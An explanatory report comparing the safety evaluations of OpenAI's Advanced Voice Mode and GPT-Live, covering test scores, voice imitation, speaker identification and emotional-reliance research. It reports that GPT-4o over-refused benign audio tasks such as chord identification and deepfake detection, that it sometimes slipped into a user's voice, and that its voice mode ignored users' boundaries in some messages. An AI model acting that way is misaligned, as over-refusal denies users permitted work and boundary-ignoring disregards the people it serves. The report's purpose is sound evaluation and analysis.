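| Self-harm | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.98 |
| Mental health | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| Sexual content | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.97 |
| Personal data | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
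| Hate | – | – | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Gore | – | – | 0.61 | 0.97 |

On the real recordings, about 26% of Advanced Voice Mode's replies about illicit behaviour were unsafe, compared with 3% for GPT-Live-1. On the synthetic mental health prompts, Advanced Voice Mode failed 43% of the time. Its smaller version did worse on both, scoring 0.60 and 0.47.

These figures don't measure how often the models fail in ordinary use. OpenAI built the first test around cases in which Advanced Voice Mode had not given ideal replies, which biases the comparison against it. If two equally safe models fail on different prompts, a test made up of the first one's failures will make the second look better. The synthetic test is somewhat fairer, because OpenAI aimed it at areas where it expected its existing models to do badly rather than at individual failures. The gap is wider on that test in all six categories the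 two tests share. But OpenAI warned that a model that scores well on clear, deliberately constructed risks may not do as well in real conversations, which are longer and more ambiguous, and in which some people keep pressing the model.

OpenAI tested the latest version of each older model, so the Advanced Voice Mode in these tests is also not the July 2024 alpha. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, but Advanced Voice Mode, which ran on a separate model with a similar base, remained available, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Willison (2026) described that voice model as being from the GPT-4o era. GPT-Live can hand difficult questions to a stronger text model, and OpenAI left this ability on during the tests, so GPT-Live's scores partly reflect the text model's safety training.

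In 2024 OpenAI had reported far higher scores, with between 93% and 100% of GPT-4o's spoken replies safe. Those tests mostly used written questions converted to speech, whereas in 2026 OpenAI looked for cases that its voice models handled badly, so the lower scores don't necessarily mean the safeguards got worse. Both sets of scores can be right, in which case the earlier tests were probably too easy to expose the weaknesses.

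The new tests still have some of the old gaps. Half of the tests use generated speech, as before, and OpenAI did not make clear whether the models in the other half received the original recordings or only the transcripts. Red teamers tried altered audio on GPT-Live, but OpenAI published no score for those attempts, so outsiders still cannot tell how well the safeguards work with noise and interruptions.

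### Imitating and recognising voices

The GPT-Live card contains almost nothing about the 2024 finding that GPT-4o occasionally lapsed into the user's own voice. Red teamers tested GPT-Live without its outer safeguards, first before any safety training and then in two later rounds. OpenAI reported that the model complied with its policies on voice cloning and impersonation by default, so it focused on sexual content, self-harm and emotional reliance. That is encouraging, but OpenAI gave no figures and did not publish a new version of the 2024 test of the classifier that cuts off unauthorised voices.

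Outside evidence on speaker identification broadly supports OpenAI's claim. In *SEA-SpeechBench* (2026), a set of speech tests for Southeast Asia, GPT-4o refused 89.5% of the questions about recognising speakers, compared with 98% in OpenAI's own test. The two tests used different questions, so the lower figure does not prove that the safeguard weakened. GPT-4o answered all the remaining questions correctly, so training seems to have taught it to refuse but did not remove the ability. If so, a speaker's privacy depends on the refusal working every time.

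The safeguards do not work every time. Lin and colleagues, at National Taiwan University, tested the October 2024 developer version of GPT-4o on tasks from a collection of 180. The model refused almost every request to guess a speaker's age or gender. When asked whether two clips came from the same person, it tended to refuse in one dataset and answer in another, although the question was essentially the same. The researchers suspected that the wording of the instructions made the difference. They did not try to get around the safeguards, so a determined user might well find more gaps.

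Lin and colleagues' results also confirm the over-refusal. Besides refusing to count speakers, GPT-4o often would not classify the genre of a piece of music or identify its chords. It also refused nearly all requests to detect deepfake audio, a task that could protect people from voice fraud. Lin and colleagues thought post-training might have led GPT-4o to decline tasks it was likely to get wrong, so some of these refusals may not be excess caution. Other models did poorly on several of the same tasks. A refusal is better than a confident wrong answer, but users get much the same apology whether GPT-4o is being too cautious or avoiding a likely error.

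### Emotional reliance, from a remark to a measurement

In August 2024, OpenAI's evidence on emotional reliance was a few things testers had said to the model. OpenAI then began research with the MIT Media Lab, which produced two papers in 2025, one on how people used ChatGPT and one reporting an experiment.

In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) used 25 automatic classifiers to look for emotional signals in conversations. Each classifier used a language model to answer a narrow question, such as whether ChatGPT had called the user by a pet name. In a first sample of 398,707 conversations from October and November 2024, most classifiers found their signal three to ten times as often in voice as in text. The signals were slightly less common on average in Advanced Voice Mode than in the older voice mode, which was built from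 three models. This counts somewhat against the theory that a more expressive voice draws people in, although Phang and colleagues noted that users might not yet have got used to the new feature.

The main analysis covered more than 3 million conversations and focused on heavy users, defined as anyone among the 1,000 most active users of Advanced Voice Mode on at least one day. About 6,000 of them spoke mostly English. Most of these users rarely or never triggered a given classifier, but a small number triggered it in more than half of their conversations. Over three months, trigger rates stayed level or fell for most users and rose for a minority. In an OpenAI survey with 4,076 replies, only a minority of heavy and ordinary users considered ChatGPT a friend.

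Unlike usage data, a randomised experiment can separate the effect of voice from the kind of person who chooses it. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports such an experiment. The researchers asked people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, and 981 completed the study. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral and professional voice, or a warmer, more engaging voice. Both voices were Advanced Voice Mode with different instructions. They also randomly assigned people to discuss set personal topics, set impersonal topics or whatever they liked.

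At the end, the researchers compared the groups' answers to several questionnaires, adjusting for time spent with ChatGPT, age, gender and earlier answers. "Problematic use" here means excessive or compulsive use that harms other parts of someone's life.

| Measure | Text | Neutral voice | Engaging voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average minutes a day | 4.35 | 5.56 | 6.16 |
| Loneliness (scale of 1 to 4), compared with text | – | −0.04 | −0.03 |
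| Emotional dependence (1 to 5), compared with text | – | −0.07 | −0.11 |
| Problematic use (1 to 5), compared with text | – | −0.03 | −0.04 |

Voice users fared slightly better than text users, contrary to what OpenAI had feared. The differences were statistically significant but small, and they faded with longer use. Among people who used ChatGPT for longer each day, the neutral voice was associated with less socialising and more problematic use than text. Across all groups, people who spent more time with ChatGPT were lonelier, socialised less and were more dependent on it.

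Comparing people who spent equal time with the chatbot favours voice, because people with a voice chatbot chose to use it for longer, up to 42% longer with the engaging voice. If a pleasant voice keeps people talking, and talking for longer makes them more dependent, the comparison leaves out one of the main ways voice could do harm. The experiment cannot settle whether longer use makes people more dependent, because it did not randomly assign how long people used ChatGPT, and lonely people may simply talk to it more.

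Voice conversations contained more emotional signals than text conversations in the usage data, but the reverse was true when people were randomly assigned to voice or text. The gap in the usage data most likely arose because people who want to chat or confide in someone tend to choose voice, not because voice makes them do so. Fang and colleagues suggested that people may disclose more by typing when others are around because it is more private.

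The experiment had no group that went without a chatbot, so it cannot show whether ChatGPT made people better or worse off overall. Phang and colleagues reported 2,539 sign-ups, and the majority who did not finish may have differed from those who did. Even the heaviest user averaged under 28 minutes a day, so the experiment also cannot show what happens to people who talk for hours.

OpenAI began routinely scoring its models for emotional reliance that October. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) defines the score as the share of replies that do not break OpenAI's policies on unhealthy dependence or attachment. The August version of ChatGPT's default text model scored 0.507, so about half its replies failed. After an update on 3 October, for which OpenAI had worked with more than 170 mental health experts, the score was 0.976. A companion score, for conversations in which the user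 shows signs of delusions, psychosis or mania, rose from 0.273 to 0.926. Both scores are for text rather than voice. OpenAI had again picked hard cases that its existing models handled badly, so the August score certainly does not mean that half of ChatGPT's ordinary replies encouraged dependence.

By July 2026 OpenAI was also scoring voice for emotional reliance, the category in which the results of the two GPT-Live tests conflict. On synthetic prompts, the new model scored 0.91, up from 0.72 for the old one. On difficult recordings from real people, it scored 0.82, down from 0.88, which means about 18% of its replies failed. OpenAI said the drop was not statistically significant but did not publish the number of recordings, and the result does not suggest any improvement.

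OpenAI's safety scores rate a model's replies, whereas Fang and colleagues measured dependence, which develops in a person over weeks. A voice model could answer every test prompt acceptably, and a lonely person could still talk to it all evening. OpenAI seems to accept this, since it promised in *Introducing GPT-Live* (2026) to measure emotional reliance over the longer term after launch.

### The move to GPT-Live

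Advanced Voice Mode works in turns. It waits for silence before it answers, so a pause for thought or background noise can make it speak too early. GPT-Live listens continuously, even while speaking, and decides many times a second whether to talk, wait, interrupt or pass a question to another model.

OpenAI presented this mainly as a way to make conversation more natural, but it could also affect safety. In the 2025 experiment, an automatic classifier flagged about 14% of the engaging voice's messages as ignoring the user's boundaries, compared with 3% in text, and Fang and colleagues thought interrupting users might be part of the reason. OpenAI had also linked some of the unprompted voice imitation in 2024 to very short or inaudible turns. A model that does not depend on separate turns may be less prone to both problems, though OpenAI has not said so.

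The checks during speech have become more varied. In 2024, the system's main response to a forbidden voice or a severe violation was to stop the output. With GPT-Live, separate checks run on what the user and the model say during the conversation. They can steer the model towards a safer reply, play a spoken safety message, show sources of help on the screen or, in more serious cases, end the call. Parents who have linked their account to a teenager's can turn voice off, and OpenAI may notify them of signs of possible self-harm.

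The new system card does not score persuasion, which the Preparedness Framework no longer tracks. The framework now tracks biological and chemical risk, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. OpenAI concluded that the GPT-Live models could not plausibly reach the High level in any of these categories without a stronger model's help. Red teamers also examined scams and manipulation, but OpenAI published no figures for that work either.

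The launch also makes it somewhat more believable that limited computing capacity, which OpenAI cited in June 2024, was a real constraint on a wide release. Voice usually costs more to run than text, but OpenAI said costs had fallen enough for it to offer the new models to free users, according to Axios' *OpenAI bets voice will become AI's primary interface with new models*. OpenAI still limits use of the feature, though far less than in 2024. Since September, Plus subscribers have had up to three hours a day with GPT-Live-1, and only the $200-a-month plan has no limit, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026).

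In October OpenAI began releasing an updated model, GPT-Live-1.1, so the July scores no longer describe the newest voice. McNeal (2026), in *OpenAI is sunsetting ChatGPT Advanced and Standard voice next month*, reported that nearly everyone who talks to ChatGPT now uses GPT-Live, and that OpenAI will retire the older voices on 11 December 2026. Advanced Voice Mode will remain only for live video and screen sharing until GPT-Live can handle them, and OpenAI has not said when that will be.
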